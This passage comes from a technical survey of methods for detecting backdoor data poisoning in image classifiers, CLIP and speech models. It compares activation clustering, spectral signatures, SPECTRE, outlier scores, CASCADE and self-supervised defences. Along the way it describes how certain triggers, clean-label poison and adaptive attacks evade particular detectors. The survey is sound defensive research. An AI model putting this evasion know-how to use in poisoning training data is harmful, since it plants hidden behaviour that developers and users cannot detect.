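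The method needs class labels but no clean data, and it assumes that poison makes up less than half of a class. In these experiments, poison made up about 10% to 33% of the target class. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method works because poisoned examples still resemble their source class, and the network must learn to distinguish that class from the target class anyway. This explanation doesn't apply to clean-label attacks, where the poisoned examples really belong to the target class.

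Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, tested activation clustering over a wider range and proposed a replacement, CCA-UD. It processes each class as follows:

1. Reduce the features to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighboring points together.
2. Cluster them with DBSCAN. A point with at least 20 points within a fixed radius (counting itself) is a core point, and core points within reach of each other join into one cluster. The data determine the number of clusters, and their sizes can differ greatly.
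3. Return to the full feature space, compute the mean of each cluster, and subtract the mean of some clean examples from the same class. Call the difference β.
4. Add β to the features of clean examples from all the other classes, and let the last layers of the network classify the results. If most of them now fall into the class under inspection, flag the cluster.

The last step tests whether the features that set the cluster apart can act as a trigger. Clean classes often contain subgroups, such as different ways of writing a 7. Adding the difference between two kinds of 7 to a picture of a 3 should not make the model classify it as a 7, but adding a trigger's features should. This requires a small set of clean examples from every class, which activation clustering doesn't need.

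On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, the two methods had these AUCs:

| Share of target class poisoned | Wrong labels: activation clustering | Wrong labels: CCA-UD | Correct labels: activation clustering | Correct labels: CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.949 | – | – |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.999 | 0.528 | 0.972 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.991 |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.996 |
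| 55% | 0.001 | 1.000 | – | – |

Activation clustering worked well when the share of poisoned examples was in the range that Chen and colleagues had tested. Below that range, k-means could not isolate the small poisoned group, and above 50% the method flagged the clean examples because they were now the smaller cluster. As expected, it needed more poison to detect the clean-label attack. Chen and colleagues also tried DBSCAN but preferred k-means for its speed and accuracy, which makes sense for clusters as large as theirs.

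The lowest poisoning rate listed, 2.5% of one class, is about 150 images, or 0.26% of the training set. Guo and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of clean examples, or about 3,000 images, so nearly all the flagged images would be clean. They also counted only successful attacks, and the clean-label attack succeeded for only three to five of the ten target classes.

### The direction of greatest variance

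Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, also treats poison as a crowd but looks for a direction instead of a cluster. If a class contains two groups with different means, the class is stretched along the line between them. For each class, the defender computes the mean feature vector R̄ and the direction v in which the features vary most, which is the top singular vector of the centered data. The score of example xᵢ is its squared projection on that direction:

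τᵢ = ( (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v )²

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and retrains the model. This requires class labels and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, but no clean data.

An invented class has ten examples with two features each. Eight are clean, two at each of the points (±1, ±1), and two are poisoned, both at (0, 5). The mean is (0, 1). The variance is 0.8 for the first feature and 4.8 for the second, and the two are uncorrelated, so v points along the second feature. Each poisoned example scores (5 − 1)² = 16, and the clean ones score 0 or 4. Removing the three highest-scoring examples would remove both poisoned ones.

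Now suppose the clean examples vary more in the first feature and lie at (±3, ±1). The first feature then has a variance of 7.2, so v points along it. The clean examples all score 9 and the poisoned ones score 0. The defender would now remove only clean examples, even though the poisoned ones are in the same place as before.

Which case occurs depends on how much variance the poison adds. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups' means differ by a vector Δ, the covariance of the mixture is

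Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poison + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ, which is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 in the example. When ε is small, halving the poison roughly halves this term, while the natural variance of the class stays the same. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates nearly all the poison if neither group has variance above σ² in any direction and ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε. This guarantee requires the means to be about 8σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, 24σ apart at 1% and 245σ apart at 0.01%. The method can also work when the groups are closer, but scarce poison is hard for it to find because it adds little variance along Δ.

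They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class (0.5% or 1% of the training set). In most runs fewer than ten poisoned images remained after filtering, and the retrained model misclassified triggered images about as rarely as a model trained on clean data. The worst run left 57 of 250, which was still too few to restore the backdoor. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a more varied "pets" class.

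The defense discards a lot of clean data. If at most 500 images can be poisoned, the defender removes 750 from each of the ten classes, so at least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean.

Other attacks evade spectral signatures. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests the method on poisoned images that carry correct labels and no visible trigger. The defence was given the poisoned class, which had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and could flag 135. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half for the best pair. The features of poisoned and clean images hardly separated, so there was no direction of unusually high variance to find. Researchers still start from spectral signatures when working with other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits the method for models of program code, where a poisoning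 rate of 1% was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

### Whitening with clean statistics

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that poison in real data often lies where the clean examples vary little, as in the second version of the example. They repeated a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of poison. Spectral signatures stopped the attack with 500 poisoned images but not with 250 or 125. With 125, filtering raised the attack success rate from 63% to 83%, because the filter removed clean images of the target class and left the poison. The result at 250 conflicts with what Tran and colleagues reported. Whether the method works probably depends on the trigger and the pair of classes.

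SPECTRE first whitens the data using statistics from only the clean examples. In the example, these have mean (0, 0) and standard deviations 3 and 1. Dividing the first feature by 3 puts the clean examples back at (±1, ±1), and the direction of greatest variance again points to the poison. With scores measured from the clean mean, the poisoned examples score 25 and the clean ones score 1.

The difficulty is that the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. Ordinary whitening uses the covariance of the whole class, poison included. It gives every direction a variance of exactly 1, so no direction stands out and part of the poison's signal is lost. SPECTRE instead estimates the clean mean and covariance with robust statistics, which a small share of bad points cannot shift far. Hayase and colleagues measured how much each choice mattered. Their table counts how many poisoned images the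 detector removed:

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels, used separately in training | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Two wave patterns, used separately in training | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label, with small pixel changes | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

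In the third and fourth attacks, each poisoned image carries only one of the patterns, and the attacker combines them all at test time. This spreads the poison over several directions, so a score based on one direction can miss much of it. SPECTRE's score therefore weighs all directions, giving more weight to those with more variance. If h is an example's whitened feature vector and Σ̃ the covariance of the whitened data, the score is

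τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

With α = 0 every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared length of h divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction alone. Neither extreme worked for every attack, and Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout.

In theory, this robust estimator needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions, but the features had 4,096 dimensions and there were only about 5,000 examples per class. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the top k directions. With k fixed at 20 or 100, it missed nearly all the poison in some attacks, so Hayase and colleagues run the detector for many values of k and keep the one that gives the highest average score. They reason that removing the right examples leaves a clean covariance against which the poison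 stands out. This method removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case. The same average score also identified the target class correctly in every attack with a success rate above 33%.

SPECTRE needs class labels and an estimate of the amount of poison, but no clean data. It assumes that the clean features of a class are roughly Gaussian in the directions it keeps, which may explain its uneven results elsewhere. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tests it on an attack against distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that stand in for large ones. Even when the defender knew the target class, SPECTRE separated the poison in a dataset of house numbers but not in CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third dataset, STL10, never exceeded 50%.

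Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCR* that all detectors that compute statistics for a whole class flag unusual clean examples and miss poison that blends in, because clean examples of one class can differ widely. In their comparison, they gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned examples, which no real defender would know. Their alternative compares each example with a mixture of clean ones, so it needs trusted data, 30 examples per class by default. Attackers can also design poison to blend in.

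### Poison as isolated points

All these detectors examine one class at a time, so they cannot run on captioned images from the web. The standard model for such data is CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its caption together and pushes apart those of mismatched pairs. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a patch to some images and replaces their captions with, say, "a photo of a banana". Attackers also need far less poison in this setting. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that a poisoning rate of 0.01% can be enough.

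They look for poison with general-purpose outlier scores, most of which are older than CLIP. The defender trains CLIP on the suspect data, then compares each image with a random batch of other examples, using the vectors of both images and captions. Four of the scores use only the distances to an example's k nearest neighbors in the batch:

- Distance to the k-th neighbor, or k-dist(q), is how far example q is from its k-th nearest neighbor. Isolated points have large values.
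- The simplified local outlier factor, SLOF, compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbor o: SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), summed over the k nearest neighbors. A value near 1 means that q lies in a region about as dense as its surroundings.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality, LID, measures how quickly new points appear as a ball around q grows. If F(r) is the probability that a random example lies within distance r of q, LID is the limit of r · F′(r) / F(r) as r shrinks to 0. For points spread evenly over a flat surface F(r) grows as r², so LID is 2.
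- Dimensionality-aware outlier detection, DAO, adds LID to SLOF as an exponent: DAO(q) = (1/k) Σ ( k-dist(q) / k-dist(o) )^LID(o).

Suppose that k = 2, that q's second-nearest neighbor is at distance 2, and that the second-nearest neighbors of q's two neighbors are at distances 0.5 and 1. SLOF is then (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. If the data are locally two-dimensional, DAO squares each ratio, which gives (16 + 4) / 2 = 10. It does this because density depends on volume. Doubling the distance to the neighbors halves the density on a line but quarters it on a surface. Using SLOF amounts to assuming that the data are locally one-dimensional everywhere.

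Poisoned images share a trigger and a caption template, so contrastive training draws them into one region, far from everything else. They usually look isolated to the defender, however, because the defender compares each image only with a random batch. Huang and colleagues could still download 2.3 million of the pairs in CC3M, a public collection of captioned images, and 0.01% of that is 230 poisoned pairs. At that rate, the probability that a given poisoned example in a batch of 1,024 has no poisoned companion is 0.9999¹⁰²³, or about 90%. Its neighbors in the batch are then all clean and far away.

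The scores don't require complete isolation. As long as a poisoned example has fewer than k companions in the batch, its k-th neighbor must be clean. Huang and colleagues ran their detectors with k = 16 on batches of 2,048. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, an example has about two companions on average and almost never as many as 16. Higher rates should cause trouble, so they tested them with a patch as the trigger. The table adds the expected number of companions to their AUCs, given in percent:

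| Poisoning rate | Expected companions | k-dist | SLOF | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75 | 99.86 | 99.86 | 99.29 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69.82 |
| 1% | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 102 | 100 | 99.87 | 99.66 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39 | 63.00 | 64.88 | 1.18 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 100 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 0.00 |

Huang and colleagues explain that at high rates the k nearest neighbors include other poisoned examples, so the defender has to raise k. This accounts for the last two rows, where each poisoned example has about 205 others in the batch, far more than 16 but fewer than 256. It doesn't account for the perfect scores at 1%, where only about 13% of poisoned examples would have fewer than 16 others in the batch, or for the near-perfect scores at 5%. In those rows a poisoned image still looks isolated even though its neighbors could all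 be poisoned too, so the poisoned region must itself be sparser than the clean ones. Huang and colleagues describe it as less dense, but they also call the poisoned examples tightly clustered. Their inclusion of captions in the batch may matter, because an image whose nearest neighbors were near-identical poisoned captions would look sparse next to them.

The usual estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares the distances to a point's nearer neighbors with the distance to its k-th neighbor. For an isolated point, these distances are about equal, which gives a high LID. A few very close neighbors make the nearer distances much smaller than the k-th, and the estimate drops. Poisoned examples therefore go from the highest LID scores to the lowest as the poisoning rate rises, and a defender who doesn't know the rate can't tell whether to flag high or low scores.

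A defender could use k = 256 from the start, because at low poisoning rates the other scores barely changed for any k between 16 and 256. With batches of 2,048, this should work at poisoning rates up to about 12%. Huang and colleagues consider even 5% unrealistic for a web dataset because of the cost to the attacker.

### Results on CLIP

Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on CC3M at poisoning rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, using either ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 as the image encoder. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer that divides the image into patches. These are some of the results, in percent:

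| Attack | ResNet-50: attack success | k-dist AUC | SLOF AUC | ViT-B/16: attack success | k-dist AUC | SLOF AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 95.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 19.0 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Faint overlaid picture | 75.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 88.4 |
| Slight warping | 83.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 12.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 36.2 | 78.3 | 86.2 |
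| Targeted, without a trigger | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.7 | 98.5 |

With ResNet-50, SLOF scored above 97% for all ten attacks. The lowest score was for the clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention a banana. These captions vary, so the poisoned pairs have less in common. To catch 95% of them, the defender would have to flag 11% of the clean pairs, compared with less than 1% for most of the other attacks. With ViT-B/16, the clean-label attack was hard to detect, but it also mostly failed. The warping attack, however, was not hard to detect even though it failed.

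Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender who wants a different encoder can first run detection with ResNet-50, then train the other model on the filtered data. Scoring all of CC3M takes about 15 minutes on four large GPUs, not counting the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the first model. On two other web datasets, the detectors did about as well against most attacks, and clean-label poison was again the hardest to find, with AUCs just under 90%.

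DAO has a better theoretical justification than SLOF but was no more accurate. Local density may matter less than the isolation picture implies. An isolation forest, which scores each point by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data, got AUCs between 94% and almost 100% with ResNet-50. It doesn't use neighborhoods, so the poison seems to be unusual compared with the whole dataset as well.

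To test the detector as a defence, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained CLIP again. The attack success rate fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks, but was still 9.6% for a color-filter trigger and 15% for the attack with three triggers and several targets. Adding a second training objective that uses only images lowered both to 0.3% or less. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet changed from 16–17% to about 16%. The filter was imprecise, discarding 230,000 pairs to remove a few hundred or a few thousand poisoned ones, but this did little harm, partly because many of the highest-scoring clean pairs were useless. Removing 1% was enough to stop the patch attack, and 5% was enough for most of the others.

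They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector, controls training, and penalizes the model for giving poisoned images high SLOF scores. The AUC rose slightly, to 100%. They think hiding in one batch doesn't help much because the defender can draw many others. This experiment tests only one way of evading the detector. The clean-label results suggest that making the poisoned pairs more varied would be a simpler way.

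In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that poisoned and clean pairs may have substantially overlapping scores in methods based on density or on the similarity between image and caption. Their detector, CASCADE, first uses pretrained encoders to pick out the pairs whose captions fit their images worst. It then measures the average similarity of each remaining doubtful caption to the captions in this group. Captions that an attacker wrote from templates about one target are very similar to each other, so they stand out as a cluster.

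CASCADE sets its threshold by conformal prediction. Let the suspicious group contain q captions, and let A be a caption's average dissimilarity to the group. For a new caption t,

p = (1 + number of captions in the group with A at least as large as A(t)) / (q + 1)

The defender keeps the pair as clean if p is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. If the poisoned captions under test are statistically interchangeable with those in the group, the chance of keeping a poisoned pair is at most that level. The guarantee fails if the group contains many clean pairs with bad captions, or if there are several targets and the group represents only one.

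On CC3M with 0.5% poison, CASCADE had an average AUC of 98.7%, and it flagged 5.8% of the clean pairs when set to catch every poisoned one. The overlap it is meant to solve is hard to see in Huang and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, which are mostly above 99%, but it does appear with ViT-B/16. CASCADE's second stage depends on the attacker using similar captions, so it would presumably struggle with the clean-label attack, where the captions are genuine and varied. The density scores are also weakest against that attack.

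### An unintended backdoor in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ran DAO on CC3M without adding any poison and looked at the images with the highest scores. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. Others were 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The cake pictures make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate at which the patch attack succeeded with ResNet-50. In a batch of 2,048, each would appear with fewer than one other cake picture on average, so they also look like isolated points.

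Nobody seems to have planted the cakes as an attack, but a model can learn a rule from them just as it can from planted images. To check, Huang and colleagues started from one of the cake pictures and searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match any image to the cake caption. When they added the resulting pattern to ImageNet photographs, it worked 92% of the time on their own model. A second pattern worked 99% of the time on a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger dataset, CC12M.

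Such a search might find a working pattern for any caption, with or without a backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes such triggers in models trained on unpoisoned data, and activation clustering could not distinguish images carrying them from clean ones. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the search for a caption about great white sharks, and the two patterns they found worked 45% and 13% of the time. The gap between the shark and cake results supports their conclusion that the cakes created a backdoor, but the comparison is not quite fair because the shark searches started from random noise and the cake search started from a picture of a cake.

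## Self-supervised and contrastive features

CLIP learned the birthday-cake rule because hundreds of similar pictures shared one caption. A model trained only on pictures has no captions to associate with them. Since 2022, several groups have built defences on such models. They train an encoder on the suspect data without its labels, then look for examples whose label doesn't fit their position in feature space. For example, a dirty-label attack might add a small square to the corner of a frog picture and label it "airplane". The encoder should place that picture among other frogs, nearly all of them labelled "frog".

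The argument for this approach is that the representation matters more than the outlier score. A simple vote among neighbors can find poisoned examples if they stay near their true class, but even an elaborate score may fail if training has moved them in among genuine examples of the target class.

### What a wrong label does to the features

Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, give a short argument using a linear classifier, which scores each class c by w_c · x. Suppose training makes the correct score for every example beat the others by a margin of at least τ. The attacker takes an image x from source class s, adds a trigger Δ and labels the result t. Fitting that example requires

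w_t · (x + Δ) − w_s · (x + Δ) ≥ τ

If the classifier still recognizes the unaltered image by the same margin, then w_s · x − w_t · x ≥ τ. Adding the two inequalities gives

(w_t − w_s) · Δ ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the source class and then supply the whole margin for the target class, so training has to give it more weight than the object in the picture, however faint the trigger is. Wang and colleagues say only that this "loosely suggests" what happens in a deep network. Only the wrong label creates this pressure, so it disappears when the model trains without labels.

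In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, once with ordinary training and once with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, and plotted the features in two dimensions. The poisoned images formed their own cluster after ordinary training but lay close to images of their true class after SimCLR.

Activation clustering relies on ordinary training to put poisoned examples in a separate cluster, which doesn't always happen. Wang and colleagues found that it stopped attacks with a small patch. It failed against a faint checkerboard over the whole image, where attack success stayed at 100%, and against a slight warping, where attack success stayed at 69%. They suggest that triggers that cover the whole image can bring the features of poisoned examples close to those of genuine examples of the target class.

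An experiment by Huang, Li and colleagues gives stronger evidence than their plots. They froze the SimCLR encoder and trained only the final layers on the full poisoned dataset, without removing any poisoned images or correcting their labels. Across four attacks, the success rate was 5% to 12%, compared with 98% to 100% after ordinary training. However, accuracy on clean images fell from about 94% to about 82% because the encoder could no longer adapt to the task.

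Their full defence recovers most of that accuracy. It ranks the training images by their loss under the frozen encoder, keeps the labels of the half with the lowest loss, and removes the labels from the rest. It then fine-tunes the whole network on both halves by semi-supervised learning, repeating the ranking after every pass over the data. Attack success stayed below 2% and accuracy returned to 91% or 92%. At most 38 of the 25,000 images that kept their labels were poisoned. When the team replaced the SimCLR encoder with a supervised one and left everything else unchanged, attack success went back up to at least 98%.

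The repeated ranking may be a weakness. Wang and colleagues tested this defence with more poisoned data and found that the checkerboard attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. They think a few poisoned images are mistaken for clean ones and cause the network to learn the backdoor. This would lower the loss on other poisoned images, so they would enter the trusted half too.

### How SimCLR and DINO learn

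SimCLR makes two altered copies of every image in a batch by cropping it at random, flipping it and changing its colors. The encoder then has to match the two copies of the same image. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the features of two matching copies, scaled to length 1, the loss for copy i is

−log [ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ) ]

where the sum covers every other copy k in the batch, including j. Here τ is a temperature, which sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and very similar features. Take a batch of two images, which gives four copies, and let τ = 0.5. If copy i has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 and 0 to the two copies of the other image, the loss is about 0.31. If it were equally similar to all three, the loss would be ln 3, or about 1.10.

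To lower the loss, the encoder has to use features that survive the alterations in both copies and differ between images. The shape of a frog usually survives, but a small square trigger in the corner may be cropped out of one copy, which makes it a poor clue. Huang, Li and colleagues attribute their results partly to this damage to the trigger and partly to the lack of labels. They got similar results with two other self-supervised methods, MoCo-v2 and BYOL. However, a trigger that covers the whole image or is very prominent can survive in both copies, and attackers have designed triggers to exploit this.

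DINO, short for "distillation with no labels", trains two copies of a network, the student and the teacher, on different versions of the same input, without pushing different examples apart. Training adjusts the student's weights to reproduce the teacher's output, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In the speech version that Thebaud and colleagues adapted, the teacher normally receives a four-second extract and the student a two-second one, each with its own added noise and echo. Clips in the speech commands dataset last at most a second, so both networks received one-second extracts.

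### Labels that disagree with their neighbors

Wang and colleagues train SimCLR on the poisoned images and then compare each image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbors in SimCLR's feature space. For CIFAR-10 they use the 2,500 nearest neighbors, half the size of a class, and reject an image if the most common label among them differs from its own. The method needs class labels but no clean data, and the defender doesn't have to know the target class or the amount of poison.

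With 1,000 poisoned images among 50,000, the vote rejected 97% of the poisoned images and 11% of the clean ones. About 5,400 of the rejected images were clean and 970 were poisoned, a precision of 15%. The 32 poisoned images left in the training set were enough for the backdoor to succeed 68.9% of the time.

To deal with the leftovers, Wang and colleagues put some of the rejected images back with new labels. If an image's neighbors agree strongly enough, it gets their label. The threshold is the 80th percentile of the agreement among accepted images, so the defender doesn't have to guess how many to relabel. A frog that carries the trigger and the label "frog" is evidence against the attacker's rule, and the classifier unlearns the backdoor. They tested each step against an attack with a small patch:

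| Features and steps | Clean images kept | Poisoned images kept | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 94.2% |
| SimCLR, rejection only | 89.0% | 3.2% | 68.9% | 91.9% |
| SimCLR, relabeling only | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 94.1% |
| SimCLR, both steps | 89.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 92.4% |
| Autoencoder, both steps | 22.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 51.2% |

The autoencoder in the last row also trained without labels, but it was nearly useless because most clean images had different labels from their neighbors. An autoencoder preserves whatever helps it reconstruct the image, such as the background color, and images that are similar in these ways often belong to different classes. Training without labels is therefore not enough for a neighbor vote to work, because the features must also group examples by the content that determines their class.

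The vote always rejects something, even when the training set is clean. On an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set, the method lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 91.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that defenders first use another method to check whether an attack has taken place.

### Majority votes on speech

Thebaud and colleagues apply the same idea to the clapped recordings, using clusters instead of individual neighborhoods:

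1. Train DINO on the poisoned clips and compute features for all of them.
2. Sort the clips into 1,000 clusters with k-means, about 86 clips per cluster on average.
3. Find the most common label in each cluster and discard every clip with a different one.
4. Fit a linear discriminant analysis, LDA, to the remaining clips. LDA finds directions in which classes lie far apart compared with the spread inside each class.
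5. Project the original dataset onto those directions, then cluster and vote again.

The LDA makes the features depend on the labels again, but only after the first vote has removed most of the wrong labels. With too few clusters, different words share a cluster and the vote discards many clean clips, while too many clusters let more poison through.

On the main attack, which poisoned 6.3% of the training set, the results were:

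| Defence | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% | 86.91% |
| Activation clustering | 4.23% | 24.39% | 99.26% | 85.28% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | 43.29% | 99.51% | 70.84% |
| DINO, first vote only | 99.57% | 7.42% | 1.72% | 93.64% |
| DINO, LDA and second vote | 99.72% | 5.50% | 0.25% | 91.37% |
| Same, but filtering one class | 99.72% | 0.26% | 5.15% | 94.93% |

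The full method discarded about 5,400 poisoned clips and 4,400 clean ones, a precision of 55%. The variant in the last row tries to discard fewer clean clips. If the attacker has only one target label, clips with other labels must be clean, so the defender can find the label that loses the most clips and discard only the flagged clips with that label. This raised the precision to about 96%. Both versions left about 15 poisoned clips in the dataset, so the difference between 0.25% and 5.15% attack success may be partly luck. When Thebaud and colleagues left 54 randomly chosen poisoned clips in the data, the success rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points.

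Filtering only one class is risky when poison is scarce. Another attack poisoned a tenth of the "no" clips, only about 310, and labeled them "left". The full method reduced attack success to 0.25%, but the version that filters one class picked the wrong class and removed none of the poison, leaving attack success at 97.53%. It probably picked the miscellaneous class, which is so large that many of its clips are removed even when it is clean. The one-class version did work when the target was "on", with just as few poisoned clips.

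Both versions failed against a loud trigger. With the clap at 50% volume instead of 10%, the full method removed only 0.02% of the poisoned clips, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. This is probably because DINO grouped the clips by the clap, so the labels within each group agreed. At 2% volume, the method removed 99.82% of the poisoned clips. Because it can miss the most obvious triggers, the method is not safe to use by itself, although a person checking the data could hear a loud clap more easily.

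Thebaud and colleagues compare their method with the two detectors from 2018, but not with the VAE that Mehlman and colleagues used against an almost identical attack with less poisoned data.

### A density model for every class

The loud clap shows that a vote among neighbors cannot detect poison that has left its true class and formed its own group. *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning* (Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2024) presents a defence with separate tests for "non-disruptive" poison, whose features stay near the true class, and "disruptive" poison, whose features leave the region where clean examples lie. The type depends on the dataset as well as the attack. A small patch was non-disruptive on CIFAR-10, while a larger logo used for the same purpose was disruptive on a set of 30 ImageNet classes.

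The method, GSSD, starts with SimCLR features and fits one small normalizing flow to each class, using the labels as given. Each flow returns a density p_y(z), which measures how typical the feature vector z is of examples labeled y. Modeling features instead of pixels is meant to avoid the misleading likelihoods that Nalisnick and Serrà found for raw images.

To find non-disruptive poison, the defender computes, for each class y, the average log p_y(z) over all examples with other labels. If many frogs, cats and trucks that carry a trigger are labeled "airplane", the airplane flow also gives clean frogs, cats and trucks unusually high densities. The defender treats a class as a target if its average exceeds a threshold.

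To find disruptive poison, the defender computes for each example the highest density that any other class gives it,

v(z) = max p_y′(z), over all classes y′ other than its label y

A clean image of an airplane looks at least slightly like a bird or a ship, but an image outside the region of clean images doesn't resemble any other class. In a class with disruptive poison, the values of v(z) form two groups, one close to zero. The defender splits them at the lowest point of the histogram between the groups and marks the class as a target if the low group contains more than 5% of the class.

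Within a target class, the score for each example is the ratio

s(z) = p_y(z) / v(z)

Some invented densities show how it behaves for pictures labeled "airplane":

| Picture | Density as airplane | Highest density in another class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine airplane | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 |
| Frog with a faint trigger | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Picture outside the clean region | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 6,000 |

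Non-disruptive poison has a low ratio and disruptive poison a high one, so the defender has to know which type is present before deciding which end of the scale to flag. (The formula that the paper prints for this last step seems to have the two cases reversed.)

GSSD treats the 15% of the target class that look most suspicious as poison and the 30% that look least suspicious as clean (15% if the poison is disruptive), and ignores the rest. These percentages are fixed, because GSSD doesn't estimate how many examples are poisoned. A classifier trains on the clean examples and all the other classes. If the poison is non-disruptive, GSSD then relabels the suspicious examples with the class that gives them the highest density, and the classifier trains on them for two more passes.

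Sabolić and colleagues tested GSSD against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them with a poisoning rate of 10%. With GSSD, the attack success rate averaged 0.48% and accuracy averaged 92.6%. The average attack success rate with the decoupling defence was 15.05%, almost entirely because it failed against one attack. GSSD's average attack success rate was 0.59% on the ImageNet subset and 0.22% on a set of faces.

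They then repeated the experiment with different encoders. BadNets stamps a small square on the image, Blend mixes in a faint picture of Hello Kitty, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The table gives attack success, with accuracy in brackets:

| Encoder | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained on the poisoned labels | 6.00% (75.1%) | 76.40% (76.7%) | 0.42% (92.4%) |
| SimCLR, trained on the poisoned images | 0.14% (91.7%) | 0.77% (92.2%) | 1.35% (93.7%) |
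| CLIP, trained elsewhere | 0.10% (91.1%) | 0.88% (93.0%) | 0.81% (94.0%) |

Every row used the same flows and tests, so the differences in results on BadNets and Blend came from the encoder. WaNet is an exception because supervised features also worked there. The CLIP result means that a defender may be able to skip self-supervised training, which takes about a third of GSSD's running time on CIFAR-10, if the public encoder has no backdoor.

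Another of their ablations makes detection look less important. Training on the filtered data without the final relabeling step left attack success at 95.92% for BadNets and 51% for Blend, because some poisoned examples had been classified as clean. When they instead trained on the whole poisoned dataset and then fine-tuned on the relabeled images, attack success was 1.48% and 1.30%. Most of the reduction came from relabeling, as it did for Wang and colleagues. Relabeling depends on finding many of the poisoned examples, but not all of them.

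The new labels were correct for about 90% of images under the ordinary attacks, but for only 42.1% under Adap-Patch and 36.5% under Adap-Blend, two attacks designed to mix poisoned and clean features. Sabolić and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to that mixing, but GSSD's fixed relabeling rate may also contribute. These attacks poisoned 1% of the training set, or 500 images, which makes a target class of about 5,500. GSSD always relabels 15% of that class, about 825 images, so at least 325 clean images get a wrong label and accuracy could not exceed about 61%.

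GSSD failed when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. Those 50 images were too few to change the target class's flow noticeably, so GSSD found no target class, changed nothing and left attack success at 99.06%. It also assumes that all the poison has the same target class.

### Attackers who aim at the encoder

The Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend attacks were designed to hide poison from detectors that use a classifier's features. GSSD reduced the success rate of both to about 0.2%, because the SimCLR features of the poisoned images were still close to those of their true classes. The decoupling defence also uses SimCLR, but Adap-Blend succeeded against it 99.97% of the time. The later stages of this defence retrain the whole network, including the encoder, on the labels it has classified as trustworthy.

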